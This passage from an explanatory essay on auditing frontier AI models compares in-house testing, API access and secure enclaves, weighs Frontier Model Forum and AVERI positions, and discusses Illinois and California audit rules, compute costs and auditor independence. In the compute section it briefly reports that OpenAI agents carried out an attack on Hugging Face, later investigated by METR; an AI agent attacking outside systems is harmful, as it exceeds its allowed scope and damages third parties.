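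Some of the proposed protections would also expose the evaluator's secrets. The paper recommends preventing theft by recording evaluators' sessions and having the company review the pattern of their questions, which would let the company learn what the test measures. Secure enclaves, which the paper also recommends, would avoid this problem.

### What a company's own reviewers can miss

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on the practices of the AI developers that belong to the forum, describes the approach these companies prefer. Outside assessment would complement a company's own testing rather than replace it. Companies would bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals" and give them only the minimum information they need.

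A model far below a dangerous level of ability needs less testing than one close to it, so some flexibility makes sense. But under this approach the company decides how close its own model is. If it underestimates the danger, it may also commission too little outside testing to discover the mistake.

The report is more persuasive on the limits of reviewing documents. It describes three ways to confirm a company's findings:

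- Replication, in which the assessor runs the company's tests again.
- A methodology review, in which the assessor checks whether the tests measure what the company claims they measure.
- A holistic review, in which the assessor checks whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions about safety.

Methodology reviews and holistic reviews can both find serious problems without any computing. For example, a reviewer might notice that a biology test measures general knowledge of microbes rather than the skills needed to make a weapon. But the Frontier Model Forum concedes that a methodology review cannot catch errors that appear only when the test runs. A holistic review depends on documents that may describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it works in practice.

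Replication can catch some of these problems, including faulty scoring and answers that vary widely after a small change to the prompt. The forum says rerunning everything takes a lot of time and compute, so assessors usually repeat only results that are surprising, important for safety or close to a danger threshold. An Illinois auditor could do the same with modest time and compute if the company allowed it.

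Independent evaluators can design their own tests as well as replicate existing ones. The forum supports this in principle but says a company's own staff could sometimes do the work if they were independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Such staff might find technical mistakes, but they would still depend on the company for their jobs, so their approval would do little to reassure anyone who distrusts the company.

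AVERI wants outside audits to go much deeper than this. Its proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, calls for secure access to information that companies do not publish. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. AVERI campaigns for outside audits, so it has an interest in expanding their role, just as the Frontier Model Forum's members have an interest in keeping control.

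### Working inside the company

The best argument for testing inside the company is that everything an evaluator needs is already there. The weights can stay on the company's servers, which have enough computing power for long tests, and evaluators can study the model's internals and ask staff how a safeguard works. Hurel and colleagues think white-box access probably gives the most accurate assessment of risk. A company may also be more willing to grant that access on its own premises, because nothing has to leave the building.

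An evaluator could test a closed model on its own machines only if the company handed over the weights, which few evaluators could protect as well as the company can. In practice, the main alternative to testing inside the company or through its API is therefore testing in an enclave on someone else's cloud.

The main argument against evaluating a model inside the company is that the company controls the test. It can record what the evaluators do, decide how much computing power they get, give them a different version of the model from the one it sells, and end the visit early. The evaluators might not know which results they missed, because they would have no independent way to repeat the test later.

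A contract could reduce these problems by guaranteeing a fixed computing budget, requiring the company to prove which version of the model it supplied, and letting evaluators keep their questions in an enclave. It could also give evaluators the right to publish after a short delay, so the company can fix any dangerous flaws first. None of these terms appears in the Illinois audit provisions or in SB 813, although California's agency could include some in its criteria.

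### Who pays for the computing

Even an investigation without access to a model's weights can need a lot of compute. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 in API credits to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That is ten times what the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent on its 21,730 rollouts. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, supplied the credits for free.

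METR also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Related models may have similar blind spots, so METR's model might have missed behavior that an unrelated one would have detected. There is no sign that OpenAI tried to influence the findings, but an evaluator that relies on free credits from the company it is investigating has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

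METR could have avoided this dependence by using an open-weight model on its own or rented hardware, as Hugging Face did. At the rental price estimated earlier, $400,000 would pay for about 435 days on an eight-GPU server that can run GLM-5.2. But a weaker model might have missed more of what the agents did.

Under the Illinois law, a paid auditor could include its computing costs in its fee. This works for routine audits but not for nonprofits, journalists or universities that want to investigate a company that has not hired them. Public computing centers could help these groups read logs and test open-weight models without taking a company's money. The centers would help with a closed model only if its developer agreed to load the weights into an enclave there.

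### Who gets to be an auditor

A fixed fee does not make an auditor fully independent, because an auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. An Illinois company must hire an auditor every year, and the audit provisions do not stop it from replacing one whose report it disliked. The published report would help outsiders spot weak audits, but the company can redact it.

A government could weaken this pressure by assigning auditors to companies or by paying the auditors from a fund that all the companies contribute to. Illinois already plans to charge large developers fees for administering its law, so it would have a way to collect the money. California's power to suspend bad auditors is a milder remedy, and it will work only if someone outside the company can tell that an audit was bad.

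Another problem is that strict entry requirements are easier for large firms to meet than for small ones. Illinois auditors must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Hurel and colleagues recommend checking evaluators' own security before giving them access, and screening their staff. These are sensible precautions for anyone who will handle secret weights.

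The Frontier Model Forum said in 2025 that few organizations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If the new rules allow only those few to audit, companies will have little choice of auditor, and the auditors will depend on a handful of very large clients. Groups like Uganda's Sunbird AI, which built its independence on running its own tests, would probably find it hard to qualify, even for a test in a language that none of the approved auditors speaks.

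Companies could let small groups contribute without giving them direct access to a model. A group could write a test, and an approved auditor could run it inside an enclave that keeps the questions secret, then send the group the model's answers to grade. The group would need expertise and an ordinary computer, but not a datacenter or permission to handle the weights.
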